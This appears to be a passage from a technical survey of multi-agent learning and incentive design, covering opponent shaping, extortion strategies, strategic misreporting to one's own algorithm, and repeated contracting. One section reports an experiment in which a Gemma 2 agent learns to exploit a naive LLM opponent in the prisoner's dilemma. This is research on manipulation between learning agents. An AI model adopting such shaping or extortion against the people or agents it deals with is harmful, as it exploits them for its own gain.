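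*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) calls a principal proactive if it updates more slowly than the agents and reactive if it updates faster. A principal who delays its reactions to discourage manipulation is proactive, and therefore leads. But leading isn't always better, and the principal may prefer to update faster and let the agents lead.

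### Why the slower side leads

Zrnic and colleagues divide time into epochs. In each epoch the slower side updates once, and then the faster side updates many times.

If the principal is proactive, the agents face the same rule throughout an epoch, so their average behaviour approaches a best response as long as their regret against that rule vanishes. The principal's observed loss is therefore close to its loss from committing to the rule. To find the best commitment, the principal shifts its rule slightly in a random direction each epoch, observes the loss, and moves away from that direction in proportion to the loss. On average these moves follow the slope of the loss downhill, although the principal never calculates the slope. If the loss is a convex function of the rule and the epochs are long enough, the principal's average shortfall over T epochs falls as T^(−1/4). After 50,000 epochs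 this is about 0.07, ignoring constants.

A reactive principal has time to find its best response between the agents' updates, so the agents' loss from each choice includes the effect of the principal's reaction. The agents don't need to know the principal's learning rule, but their average policy regret, which takes the principal's reactions into account, must approach zero. Both sides' average losses then approach what they would have been if the agents had committed first.

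### When both sides prefer the agents to lead

Suppose a platform predicts an outcome by multiplying each agent's score by a weight θ. Honest scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome equals the honest score plus noise. The agents want high predictions and can all raise their scores by the same amount μ, up to 2. Without the noise term, the platform's loss is ½[(1 − θ)² + μ²θ²], and the agents gain μθ.

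- If the platform leads, the agents raise their scores by the full 2 whenever the weight is positive. The platform's best weight is then 0.2. It loses 0.4 and the agents gain 0.4.
- If the agents lead, the platform responds with θ = 1/(1 + μ²), so the agents gain μ/(1 + μ²). This is highest at μ = 1, where the weight is 0.5. The platform loses only 0.25 and the agents gain 0.5.

When agents lead, they manipulate their scores less, because the platform gives less weight to a score that they manipulate more. Leading can't hurt them, because they could still raise their scores by 2 and the platform would respond with the same weight of 0.2 as when it led. The platform benefits from the reduced manipulation. If agents could raise their scores by at most 1, they would do so in either order, and the outcomes would be the same.

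The platform's rule in this example has no constant term. With one, the platform could subtract a shift that all agents make. Zrnic and colleagues also study logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a positive label, such as a loan being repaid. Here only agents whose true label is negative manipulate their features, by at most a distance B, and this doesn't change their true label. For any distribution of honest features, neither side is worse off when the agents lead.

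Zrnic and colleagues simulated this case with 100 data points and one feature, centred on 2 for positive cases and −2 for negative ones. Each run lasted 50,000 epochs, and the faster side updated 200 times per epoch. When the limit on manipulation, B, was 2 and 10% or 50% of labels were positive, both sides did clearly better if the agents led. With 90% positive labels, or with B = 1, who led made no difference in the long run. In a second set of simulations, manipulation had no limit but reduced the agents' payoff. Both sides again did better when the agents led, but the advantage shrank as this reduction grew and as positive labels became more common.

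The model treats the agents as a single player who chooses one shift for everybody. An applicant acting alone would have little reason to hold back, because one person's score hardly affects the rule. So the agents have to coordinate, as some drivers do when they log off together to trigger surge prices.

The model also lets only the principal choose how fast it updates. If both sides could choose and both wanted to lead, each would try to update more slowly than the other. Zrnic and colleagues note that this might prevent any interaction.

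### Slow taxes and patient taxpayers

Some methods for setting taxes and subsidies rely on the principal being slow. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), a planner taxes each player according to its externality, the harm that one more unit of its activity does to others. If x_k is a player's action in round k and p_k is its tax per unit, the two sides update as follows:

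x_{k+1} = (1 − a_k) x_k + a_k f(x_k, p_k)

p_{k+1} = (1 − b_k) p_k + b_k e(x_k)

Here f(x, p) is the action that the player's learning rule recommends, and e(x) is the externality. The step sizes a_k and b_k shrink over time, but slowly enough that both sides can keep adapting. The ratio b_k/a_k must shrink to zero, so that the tax changes more and more slowly relative to the players' actions. For example, with a_k = k^(−0.6) and b_k = k^(−0.9), the step sizes in round 1,000 are 0.016 for the actions and 0.002 for the tax.

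Suppose a factory would ideally produce 2 units, and producing x instead costs it ½(x − 2)². Its pollution costs the neighbours ½x², so the externality of one more unit is x. At a tax of p per unit, the factory produces 2 − p. The tax stops changing when it equals the externality, at p = 1 and x = 1, which minimises total cost. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that any point where their process stops changing is socially optimal, if each tax leads to a unique equilibrium and the social cost is strictly convex. Whether the process reaches such a point depends on further conditions, which they verify for some games, including one about road tolls.

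*Adaptive Incentive Design* (Ratliff and Fiez, 2018) describes an earlier method in which the planner estimates the players' costs while setting their incentives. The planner assumes that the players either play a Nash equilibrium under the current incentives or follow a myopic rule, and it corrects its estimates whenever their responses differ from its predictions. Maheshwari and colleagues call this a single-timescale method because the planner doesn't wait for the players to settle. In the factory example, the planner would infer the ideal output by adding the tax to the actual output.

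Both methods fail if the players anticipate the planner's updates. A perfectly patient factory knows that its tax rate will end up equal to its output, so it minimises ½(x − 2)² + x² and produces only 2/3. Its own cost, including the tax, falls from 1.5 to 1.33, while the total cost to society rises from 1 to 1.11. A planner who applied Ratliff and Fiez's assumptions to these data would conclude that the factory's ideal output was 4/3 instead of 2.

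The planner adapts more slowly than the factory here but still ends up as the follower, because the factory considers the tax it will eventually face, not just today's. The size of the distortion depends on how slowly the planner moves compared with the factory's effective horizon. If the tax moves 1% of the way towards the externality each round, a factory with γ = 0.9 settles at an output of 0.96, close to the optimum, while one with γ = 0.999 settles at 0.69. Shrinking steps would eventually remove the distortion for any factory that discounts the future, but they also make the planner slower to correct a wrong tax. The problem is less of a concern with road tolls, since a single driver has too little influence to change the toll.

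### Calculating an effect on another's learning

A learner can calculate how its present behaviour will change the other side's next update, instead of waiting for the other side to settle. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced this idea in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA). Computer scientists call such methods opponent shaping, even when the two sides have interests in common.

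Suppose the first learner controls x and has payoff U(x, y), while the second controls y and has payoff W(x, y). The second is a naive learner, which means that it treats x as fixed and moves y in the direction that raises its own payoff. With a step size of η, its next update is

Δy = η ∂W/∂y.

A LOLA learner chooses x to raise U(x, y + Δy), its payoff after that update. For a small update, this is approximately

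U(x, y) + Δy ∂U/∂y.

Because Δy depends on x, differentiating with respect to x produces an extra term. Foerster and colleagues treat ∂U/∂y as fixed in this step, which gives

∂U/∂x + η (∂U/∂y)(∂²W/∂x∂y).

The first part is the gradient a naive learner would follow. The extra term is what the first learner gains from a higher y, multiplied by the effect of x on the second learner's next move.

For example, suppose an employer provides equipment x at a cost of ½x², and a worker's effort y is worth y to the employer. Better equipment makes effort more rewarding, so the worker's payoff is xy − ½y². A naive employer sees only the cost of equipment, so its gradient is −x and it cuts equipment to zero. The worker then stops making an effort, and both get nothing.

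For a LOLA employer, ∂U/∂y and ∂²W/∂x∂y are both 1, so the gradient is −x + η. If η = 0.5 and both x and y start at 0.2, the gradient is +0.3 instead of −0.2, and the employer buys more equipment. The employer stops at x = 0.5, and the worker's effort rises to y = 0.5. The employer then gets 0.375 and the worker 0.125.

The best commitment is x = 1, which gives each side 0.5. LOLA finds it if η = 1, because a single step of that size takes the worker to a best response. With η = 2, the employer would provide 2 units of equipment and gain nothing. The result depends on how large a step the employer expects the worker to take.

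*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) distinguishes shaping the other player's update from anticipating it. An employer who anticipated the worker's update would calculate its own gradient at the worker's next level of effort. This would change nothing here, because the employer's gradient is −x at any level of effort.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Pairs of naive learners ended up defecting and got about −2 a round, while pairs of LOLA learners learned to play something close to tit-for-tat. The basic method requires the other side's payoffs and current strategy, but Foerster and colleagues also give a version that estimates the strategy from behaviour.

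### Paying another learner to change

A learner may also be able to reward other agents directly. In the Escape Room game from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), a player gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only while another player pulls a lever and loses 1 for doing so. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to discover that rewarding the other player for pulling the lever is worthwhile, because the giver loses reward immediately, while the recipient's behaviour changes only after many updates, usually in later episodes.

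Their method, called LIO, takes the recipient's learning into account:

1. The players play an episode with the current payments.
2. Each recipient updates its strategy, counting the payments as part of its reward.
3. The players play a new episode with the updated strategies.
4. The giver adjusts its payments to raise its own reward in the new episode, minus what it paid in the earlier one.

The giver uses the chain rule to adjust the payment. Let q be the probability that the recipient pulls the lever and r the payment for doing so. Pulling costs the recipient 1, so it gains r − 1, and in a simplified version its update is q′ = q + 0.2(r − 1). The giver expects 10q′ from the new episode and paid qr on average in the earlier one. Raising r by 1 increases q′ by 0.2 and the average payment by q, so the giver's gradient with respect to r is 10 × 0.2 − q. When q is 0.1, this is 1.9, and the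 giver raises the payment. Once the recipient always pulls the lever, a higher payment no longer changes its behavior, and the giver lowers r until it only just covers the recipient's cost.

A LIO learner can give other agents rewards separately from its own actions in the game, whereas a LOLA learner can influence them only through its actions. LIO also measures this influence after the other agents have updated, while LOLA predicts it beforehand. With exact gradients, two LIO learners provably reach mutual cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

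*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the same ability to a central designer who wants to raise total welfare. The designer adjusts its incentives after every update by the agents, without waiting for them to converge. In an Escape Room with five agents and two levers, three agents can leave and earn a total of 30. After subtracting 2 in penalties for pulling the levers and just over 2 for the incentives, the best possible result is nearly 26, and the method reached about that level. With ten agents and five levers, it reached about 40, which was also the best possible. A designer that used ordinary reinforcement learning solved the game in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the tuning.

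The same method set tax rates in a simulated economy where agents gather materials, trade and build houses, with the goal of maximizing productivity multiplied by equality. The method did better than both US federal tax rates and the designer trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but each method had only four runs. When the agents had first trained without taxes, welfare collapsed partway through one of the four runs.

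In another run, the designer began with high taxes on skilled agents. Equality rose at once, but the agents then learned to earn less, and economic activity reached its lowest point around episode 8,900. The designer later changed its rates, and production recovered. The designer looks only one update ahead, which may be why it missed a response that took thousands of episodes to develop. The simulated agents adapted to the taxes but, unlike the patient factory, never tried to influence them.

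### When both sides look ahead

LOLA assumes that the other side is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this assumption inconsistent when both sides use LOLA, and describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant" because each learner expects to shape the other without having to adapt in turn.

Suppose two neighbours fish from the same pond. Each gains 2 per unit of its own catch and loses the square of the total catch. Two naive learners settle at a total catch of 1, with a payoff of 0 each if they share it equally. If one of them switches to LOLA with η = 0.1, it catches more because it expects the other to cut back. The naive neighbour cuts back until it catches nothing. The LOLA learner then catches 1.25 and gets 0.94, while the neighbour gets −1.56. If both use LOLA, each expects the other to cut back, but neither does. Starting from equal catches, they again reach a total of 1.25, but each gets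 −0.31.

*COLA* proposes that each learner should predict the update the other will actually make. *LOQA* (2024) describes another remedy, stable opponent shaping, which blends LOLA with a method that is guaranteed to converge under suitable conditions. Foerster and colleagues found that, in the prisoner's dilemma, a learner gained nothing by anticipating a LOLA learner's update in turn.

Looking further ahead can also prevent cooperation. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) trained pairs of LOLA learners that each simulated several naive updates by the other. The pairs cooperated when they simulated only a few updates, but not when they simulated many. With twenty, they tried to extort each other. Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma means rewarding cooperation just enough to keep the other side cooperating,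 while taking most of the gains. After a few updates the simulated opponent still resembles the real one, which is also trying to extort, but after many it has become an ordinary naive learner, against which extortion looks profitable.

Advantage Alignment is a simpler method that doesn't simulate updates. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains that the method adds a term to the agent's usual estimate of how good an action is. The term is the action's value to the other players multiplied by how well the agent has done recently, so the agent favours the others after good results and works against them after bad ones. The method can handle more than two players and continuous actions.

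### Learning to shape from experience

A learner can also discover its influence by watching the other side learn. Meulemans and colleagues train an agent against a naive learner over a long series of episodes. The naive learner updates after every batch of episodes, while the agent updates more slowly, only at the end of the series. The agent remembers the whole series and aims to maximize its total reward over it.

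If the naive learner plays a batch of 100 games in parallel and updates on all of them, one action by the agent changes that update by only about a hundredth, but the update then affects all 100 games. A method that credits each action only with later rewards in its own game therefore misses almost all of that effect. Meulemans and colleagues instead credit each action with later rewards from every game.

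Their agents learned to extort naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma. When two agents that had learned extortion then trained against each other, both became more cooperative. Agents trained in a mixed group of naive learners and agents like themselves also learned to cooperate with each other, but agents trained without naive learners kept defecting. Extorting naive learners earns more than defecting against them, so the agents had a reason to stop defecting. Once they also faced other extorters, they had a reason to demand less. Agents trained with an earlier method, M-FOS, ended up defecting in the same mixed group.

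Meulemans and colleagues found a similar pattern in a game where two players pick apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Players can also freeze each other temporarily. Naive players did more of the cleaning when they faced the new agents, yet they earned more than they did against agents trained with the older methods. When two of the new agents played each other, they shared the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less often.

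Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested shaping between language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters. In each trial they played five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner updated after every episode and the shaper only after all five. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

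| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken, where each wants the other to swerve | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt, where both gain most by hunting together | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, the shaper led its opponent to the outcome that was best for both. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent kept cooperating while the shaper defected almost every time. The opponent earned 0.10 but could have secured at least 1 by always defecting, so an agent with low regret would not have kept cooperating for long. The shaper also saw a summary of earlier play, but a naive learner given a summary of the current episode didn't achieve the same effect. The experiments used only one small model, and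 the players could not talk to each other. A stronger model might recognize what the shaper is doing, or might be better at shaping.

In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance who would learn quickly and who slowly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) remove this division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Each of their agents adapts quickly to its opponent within a 100-round game by conditioning on the history of play, and also learns slowly across games as training changes its network.

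The agents played half their games of the prisoner's dilemma against each other and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without knowing which they faced. They learned to cooperate under two different training methods. They defected instead if they knew from the start whom they were facing, or if they trained only against each other.

To find out why, Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt to fixed strategies and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. When two such extorters trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation, as in the work of Meulemans and colleagues. This required the agents to remain adaptable, which also left them open to extortion. An agent that ignores how its opponent plays is safe from extortion, but it gives its opponent no reason to cooperate.

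## Which learning rule should an agent adopt if others can anticipate it?

Because adaptable agents can be extorted, an agent who hands its decisions to an algorithm has to consider how others will respond to that algorithm. Choosing a learning rule is the first move in the meta-game. If the agent commits to a rule that the principal can see, the agent leads and the principal plays a best response.

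### A bidder whose algorithm gives its value away

Advertisers often use automated bidding without knowing how a platform sets its reserve prices. In *Robust Learning with Private Information*, Okumura studies an agent in this position. The agent can't tell whether the principal adapts to its behaviour, so it commits to an algorithm. Its type stays the same for all T rounds, and in each round it sees only the outcome of the action it took.

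A stationary principal draws its terms from the same distribution each round. An adaptive principal knows the agent's learning algorithm, watches the agent's actions and sets terms to maximise its own expected revenue. It knows how likely each agent type is, but not which type it faces. Neither side discounts the future.

Suppose an advertiser values a slot at either 0.50 or 0.80 and bids high or low in each round. A low bid never wins, while a high bid wins and costs the reserve price. Against a stationary principal, the advertiser should bid high if the average price is below its value. Standard algorithms learn this quickly, including EXP3, which shifts probability towards actions that have earned high rewards.

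An adaptive principal can exploit such an algorithm in two steps:

1. It sets the price at 0.65 for a while. A high bid then earns 0.15 for an advertiser with the higher value and loses 0.15 for one with the lower value. The algorithm soon bids high most of the time for the first and low most of the time for the second.
2. It charges 0.79 or 0.49 from then on, depending on what it has seen. Either way, the advertiser gains 0.01 from a high bid, so the algorithm learns to keep bidding high.

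In a long game, the first step takes up a tiny share of the rounds, and the principal can shrink the advertiser's margin to almost nothing. If the two values are equally likely, the principal earns nearly 0.65 a round on average. The best single price, 0.50, would earn 0.50 a round. With more than two types, the principal first tests a price between the two highest values, then works down.

### Why low regret forces the agent to answer

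Okumura proves that an adaptive principal can do this to any algorithm with no external (ordinary) regret. In the long run, the agent's average payoff falls to zero, whatever its type.

Such an algorithm must do well against every possible sequence of prices, including one in which the terms become worthless as soon as the test at 0.65 ends. In that sequence, an algorithm that held back during the test could not make up for it later. So the algorithm has to respond to the test price as if nothing came afterwards, and its response reveals the agent's type.

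Suppose the game lasts 100 million rounds and the algorithm's expected regret never exceeds 10,000. An advertiser with the higher value loses 0.15 with every low bid during the test, so it makes at most about 67,000 low bids on average. The same limit applies to the high bids of an advertiser with the lower value. If the principal tests for 2.7 million rounds, less than 3% of the game, and infers the advertiser's value from the more common bid, it will be wrong at most 5% of the time.

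Low swap regret doesn't help the agent here, although it capped the principal's gains when the principal knew the agent's payoffs. An algorithm with low swap regret also has low external regret, so the test works on it too.

Some algorithms do well against a stationary principal without having low regret in general, but the standard ones have weaknesses. Uniform exploration, for example, tries every action equally often and then always uses the one that did best, so the principal can offer a low price during the trial and raise it afterwards.

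### Testing whether the terms have changed

Okumura proposes an algorithm that also begins with equal trials but adds a threat to leave:

1. It tries every action equally often, whatever the agent's type, and records how often each action wins and what it costs.
2. It picks the action with the best average payoff and repeats it, comparing the new results with the record.
3. If the new win rate or cost is clearly different from the recorded one, it opts out for the rest of the game.

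The principal learns nothing about the agent's type in the first phase, because every type behaves identically. By the time the types act differently, the principal can't change the terms much without permanently losing the agent. It therefore has to choose one set of terms for all types, like a seller with a single sale to make. In the long run, each type gets at least what it would get from the terms that maximise expected revenue in a single round.

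When the two values are equally likely, those terms are a price of 0.50, the same price a perfectly patient buyer who knew the seller's rule would pay. An advertiser with the higher value then keeps 0.30 a round instead of almost nothing. But if more than five-eighths of advertisers have the higher value, the best single price is 0.80, and the guarantee no longer assures either type of any surplus.

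The first phase uses about T^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3) rounds for each action, or 24,000 in a game of a million rounds. Regret against a stationary principal is of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. A second version of the algorithm shortens this phase to √T rounds for each action, or 1,000 in the same game. It then gradually drops the actions that do clearly worse, checking each remaining action against its own record. These later choices reveal the agent's type, but by then the principal can no longer use that information. Regret against a stationary principal falls to order √T, the best possible rate apart from logarithms. Both results require the agent to have more actions than there are types.

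A shorter record gives a less precise estimate. The usual confidence interval extends √(2 log T/n) on either side of an average of n observations. In a game of a million rounds, this is about 0.03 for a record of 24,000 rounds and 0.17 for one of 1,000. The principal could therefore raise its price considerably before the second version reacted, so the guarantee is meaningful only for much longer games.

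Leaving for good can also be a mistake. A seller whose costs rise, or whose prices follow the seasons, would trigger the agent's exit without trying to exploit anyone. The agent must also commit to staying away even if the principal later offers it a good price, which is as hard as it is for a principal to commit to ignoring new data.

### Lying to your own software

An agent with an ordinary algorithm could protect itself by giving it a false type. If an advertiser with a value of 0.80 enters 0.50, its algorithm will bid like a low-value advertiser's. A principal who assumes the bids are truthful will then charge 0.49. But if the principal is stationary and always charges 0.65, the algorithm will stop bidding and the advertiser will miss a gain of 0.15 a round.

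Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study what parameters, such as production costs, users should enter into their regret-minimising algorithms when everyone uses one. The algorithms play each other repeatedly, and each user receives their average payoff, calculated from their true parameters. In the games that Kolumbus and Nisan analyse, the algorithms' average play approaches the only equilibrium of the game defined by the reported parameters.

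In one example, two firms choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs either firm 1/2. If the firms report costs of x₁ and x₂, and both stay in the market, their algorithms settle on outputs of

q₁ = (1 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3 and q₂ = (1 + x₁ − 2x₂)/3.

A firm that reports a lower cost makes its own algorithm produce more and its rival's algorithm produce less. The first firm maximizes its true profit by reporting x₁ = (2 − x₂)/4, which is 3/8 if the other firm is honest. If both firms choose their best reports, each reports 2/5.

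| Reported costs | Outputs | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

The output of 1/4 in the second row is what the first firm would choose if it could commit before its rival moved. The false report makes the firm a Stackelberg leader even though its algorithm isn't designed to influence anyone. When both firms try to lead, they produce too much and both earn less, while their customers benefit from the lower price. If one firm has much lower costs than the other, it can sometimes report a cost so low that the rival stops producing. The low-cost firm then earns at least as much as it would under honest reports.

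False reports can also help both users. In another example from Kolumbus and Nisan, one user's software picks the top or bottom row of a table and the other's picks the left or right column. The row user gets 1 from the top row and 2 from the bottom row if the column is left, and 3 and 4 if it is right. The bottom row is always better, so if the row user reports honestly, their software learns to play it. The other user's software responds with the left column, and the row user gets 2.

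The row user would do better if the column algorithm played right, but that algorithm prefers right only when the row algorithm plays top often enough. Suppose the row user claims that the top-left cell is worth 5 instead of 1. Its algorithm then plays top half the time, the column algorithm plays right three-quarters of the time, and the row user's true payoff rises to 3. The column user can improve its own payoff with a false report that makes the row algorithm play top even more often. In the limit, the algorithms almost always play top and right, which gives the row user 3 and the column user 4, more than each gets with honest reports. Here the column user benefits when the row user leads, whereas in the production example the leader takes sales from its rival.

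In games similar to matching pennies, where the two users want opposite outcomes, each can gain by lying if the other is honest. But once both have chosen their best reports, their payoffs are the same as if both had been honest.

Rules that reward people for honesty may not do so when they use learning software. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is normally best. Kolumbus and Nisan found in a companion paper that users of learning software can gain in this auction by misreporting their values to their software. In a first-price auction, where people normally bid below their value, users do best to tell their software the truth.

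### Choosing how fast to learn

Users may also be able to choose how fast their software learns. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies two firms whose algorithms choose between a high and a low price. The low price is better for each firm whatever its rival does, so both algorithms end up charging it. But the firms also count the profits they earn before then, which depend on how quickly the algorithms settle on the low price.

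In one example, each firm gets 8 if both charge the high price and −1 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it gets 9 and the other gets −3. Switching to the low price therefore gains a firm 1 against a high-price rival but 2 against a low-price rival. Each firm's algorithm moves toward the low price in proportion to this gain, so when one firm cuts its price sooner, the other firm's algorithm moves toward the low price faster too.

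If both algorithms start with a 90% chance of charging the high price and the rival's algorithm learns at a rate of 1, a firm that discounts the future at a rate of 1 does best with a learning rate of about 0.91. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that a range of games of this kind have an equilibrium in which both firms deliberately limit their learning speed. Customers then pay high prices for longer, but a regulator who checked only the prices the algorithms settle on would find nothing wrong.

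The opposite happens if a firm gains more from undercutting when its rival's price is high. In that case, a firm that learns faster slows its rival's learning, so each firm always wants to learn faster, and there is no equilibrium unless learning speed has an upper limit.

### Learning rules that are best responses to each other

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, argue that regret is the wrong standard when the opponent can react. They imagine a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma who could face either of two opponents. One cooperates forever if the player cooperates in the first round, and otherwise defects forever. The other cooperates forever if the player defects in the first round, and otherwise defects forever. No learning rule can do well against both, because the player's first move determines how the opponent will act from then on, before the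 player has had any chance to learn which opponent it faces.

"Efficient Learning Equilibrium" proposes that learning rules should be best responses to each other. In an efficient learning equilibrium, neither player can gain noticeably by switching to a different rule, whatever the payoffs of the game turn out to be. Both players must also come to earn about what they would have earned in a Nash equilibrium if they had known the game from the start, and the number of rounds this takes must grow only polynomially with the number of actions and the required precision. The players don't need shared beliefs about which game is likely.

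Brafman and Tennenholtz construct a pair of learning rules for two players with k actions each. The players spend k² rounds trying every pair of actions, then compute a Nash equilibrium and play it. If one player departs from this plan, the other tries to keep that player's payoff as low as possible.

The punisher may not yet know the payoff from every pair of actions, so it assumes that untried pairs give the deviator nothing. Each time this assumption is wrong, the punisher learns the true payoff and adjusts. There are only k² pairs, so the deviator can't profit from the punisher's mistakes for long.

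This requires both players to see each other's payoffs. If they can't, a player may gain by pretending to be in a different game, as the following example shows.

| Actions of players 1 and 2 | Player 1 | Player 2 in game A | Player 2 in game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, left | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Top, right | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Bottom, left | 5 | 11 | −100 |
| Bottom, right | 1 | 10 | 500 |

The only equilibrium is top and left in game A, but bottom and right in game B. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so it has to infer which game they are playing from what player 2 does. In game A, player 2 can get 10 instead of 9 by behaving as it would in game B, which leaves player 1 with 1 instead of 6. So no pair of learning rules can be an efficient learning equilibrium for both games.

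The problem disappears if the players always receive the same payoff, because neither has a reason to deceive the other. They can act at random for a while and then each repeat the action that brought the best result, even if neither can see what the other does.

A Nash equilibrium may be a poor target for a learning rule. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's prisoner's dilemma, both players get −5 in equilibrium but would get 2 if they cooperated. If the players can see each other's payoffs and pay each other, there are learning rules in equilibrium that maximise their joint payoff. *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2012) also requires the rules to recover if players temporarily fail to follow them.

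### Ruling out bad algorithms

An agent may not be able to count on its opponent using a matching rule. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) considers a learner who knows its own payoffs but not its opponent's. The opponent sees the learner's algorithm and plays whatever sequence of actions is best for itself in the long run. One algorithm dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much against every possible opponent and clearly more against some. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it.

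One way to compare learning algorithms is to look at how often each pair of actions, one by the learner and one by the opponent, can occur in the long run. An algorithm's menu is the set of all combinations of these frequencies that an opponent can bring about against it. The opponent picks its favourite from this menu.

All algorithms with low swap regret have the same menu. It contains every fixed strategy of the opponent, paired with the learner's best response to it, and all averages of these pairs. The menu of any other no-regret algorithm contains all of this and may contain more.

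Some additions to the menu only hurt the learner. Under the free-fall contract, for example, the worker ended with a total of 0, which it could have secured by idling. If the worker's algorithm made this outcome impossible, the principal would have to pick another from the menu, and none is worse for the worker. For this reason, other algorithms dominate multiplicative weights and its relatives in some games. No algorithm dominates one with low swap regret.

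Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that a no-regret algorithm whose menu has finitely many corners is Pareto-optimal exactly when everything it adds to the low-swap-regret menu gives the learner more than the minimum payoff. Infinitely many algorithms meet this condition.

A Pareto-optimal algorithm can still do badly against a particular opponent. In the two-by-two game that illustrated commitment, always playing U leaves the row player with no swap regret but earns only 1. Playing U and D equally often would earn 2.5. But against a column player who always prefers R, always playing U earns 3 and the equal mix earns 2.5. Neither rule dominates, so the choice depends on which opponents the learner expects to meet.

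If the learner knows how likely each kind of opponent is, it can choose the best no-regret algorithm for that mix. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* that the best algorithm does not always have low swap regret, even if only one kind of opponent is possible.

### Known, redrawn and fixed types

Whether a simple learning algorithm helps or hurts an agent depends on what the principal can learn from the agent's behaviour.

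| Agent's type | What the principal can learn | Against low external regret | Against low swap regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the principal | Nothing new about the agent's payoffs | It can sometimes beat its best fixed strategy | It cannot |
| Private and redrawn every round | How common each type is | It can sometimes beat the best single-round terms | It cannot, if the algorithm suits games with private types |
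| Private and fixed | The agent's type in every later round | It can take almost the whole surplus | It can take almost the whole surplus |

If the principal already knows the agent's payoffs, the agent reveals nothing new by learning quickly. The agent may even prefer an algorithm that the principal can exploit, since a free-fall contract sometimes leaves both better off.

If the agent's type changes every round, the principal can't use an honest response today to infer the agent's type tomorrow. According to Okumura, this is why earlier studies could classify some learning algorithms as safe from manipulation. When the type is fixed, the principal can use a single accurate inference for the rest of the game, and the same algorithms leave the agent with nothing.

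Many real agents fall between the last two cases. An advertiser may value each visitor to a website differently, while the average value barely changes for months. An algorithm that is safe when values are redrawn each round could still reveal that average. If a platform learned the average, it could raise its reserve price for this advertiser alone.

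## What changes when the principal learns from several agents at once?

A principal with one agent can use what it learns only to change that agent's terms, but a principal with several can also use it to choose among them, for instance when deciding which fund manager to hire or whose forecast to follow. An agent with a poor record may then lose the business altogether, so agents have a reason to look good.

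### Competing for the next contract

*Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (Collina, Gupta and Roth, 2024) studies a college endowment that chooses in every round among several fund managers and a free outside option, such as an index fund. The endowment offers whichever manager it hires the same contract every time, for example a fixed share of any return above the index.

The manager then chooses an effort level between 0 and 1. More effort raises the expected return but costs the manager more. The endowment sees only the return, and it never finds out what the other managers would have earned. The managers know the endowment's selection rule and each other's costs and beliefs about the markets, and after each round they see what the hired manager did. Their beliefs about the markets may be wrong.

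As in other repeated games, threats can support many equilibria here, including some in which the managers agree to put in little effort. Collina and colleagues exclude these by looking for a non-responsive equilibrium, in which each manager's effort may depend on past market events but not on what the other managers did. In such an equilibrium, no manager can gain by switching to another plan, even one that reacts to the others.

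They prove that an equilibrium of this kind exists for every selection rule the endowment might use:

1. Suppose at first that managers can only use plans that ignore each other's actions. This restricted game has an equilibrium, though the managers may choose their effort at random.
2. Replace each random effort with its average. The probability of each outcome is linear in effort, so the endowment sees the same distribution of returns and the other managers are unaffected. The manager does at least as well as before, because each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the last.
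3. Now let managers react to each other again. Everyone else is following a plan with no randomness, so a manager who has seen the market events and the endowment's random draws can already work out what the others did. Reacting to their actions therefore brings no gain.

The managers may still prefer to collude, and the endowment's guarantees don't cover that case.

### Why competition raises effort

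A selection rule is monotone if a better return in one round never lowers a manager's chance of being hired later. Under such a rule, managers work at least as hard as they would if the endowment had guaranteed them the contract for the whole game.

Suppose effort a produces an expected return of a, the manager receives 20% of it, and the effort costs the manager 0.2a². A manager with a guaranteed contract maximises 0.2a − 0.2a² in each round and chooses a = 0.5. Now suppose the manager has to compete, and that full effort this round, compared with none, adds two to the number of later rounds the manager can expect to work. If each of those rounds is worth about 0.04 to the manager, effort this round is worth a further 0.08a. The manager maximises 0.28a − 0.2a² and chooses a = 0.7. The endowment keeps 0.56 on average instead of 0.40.

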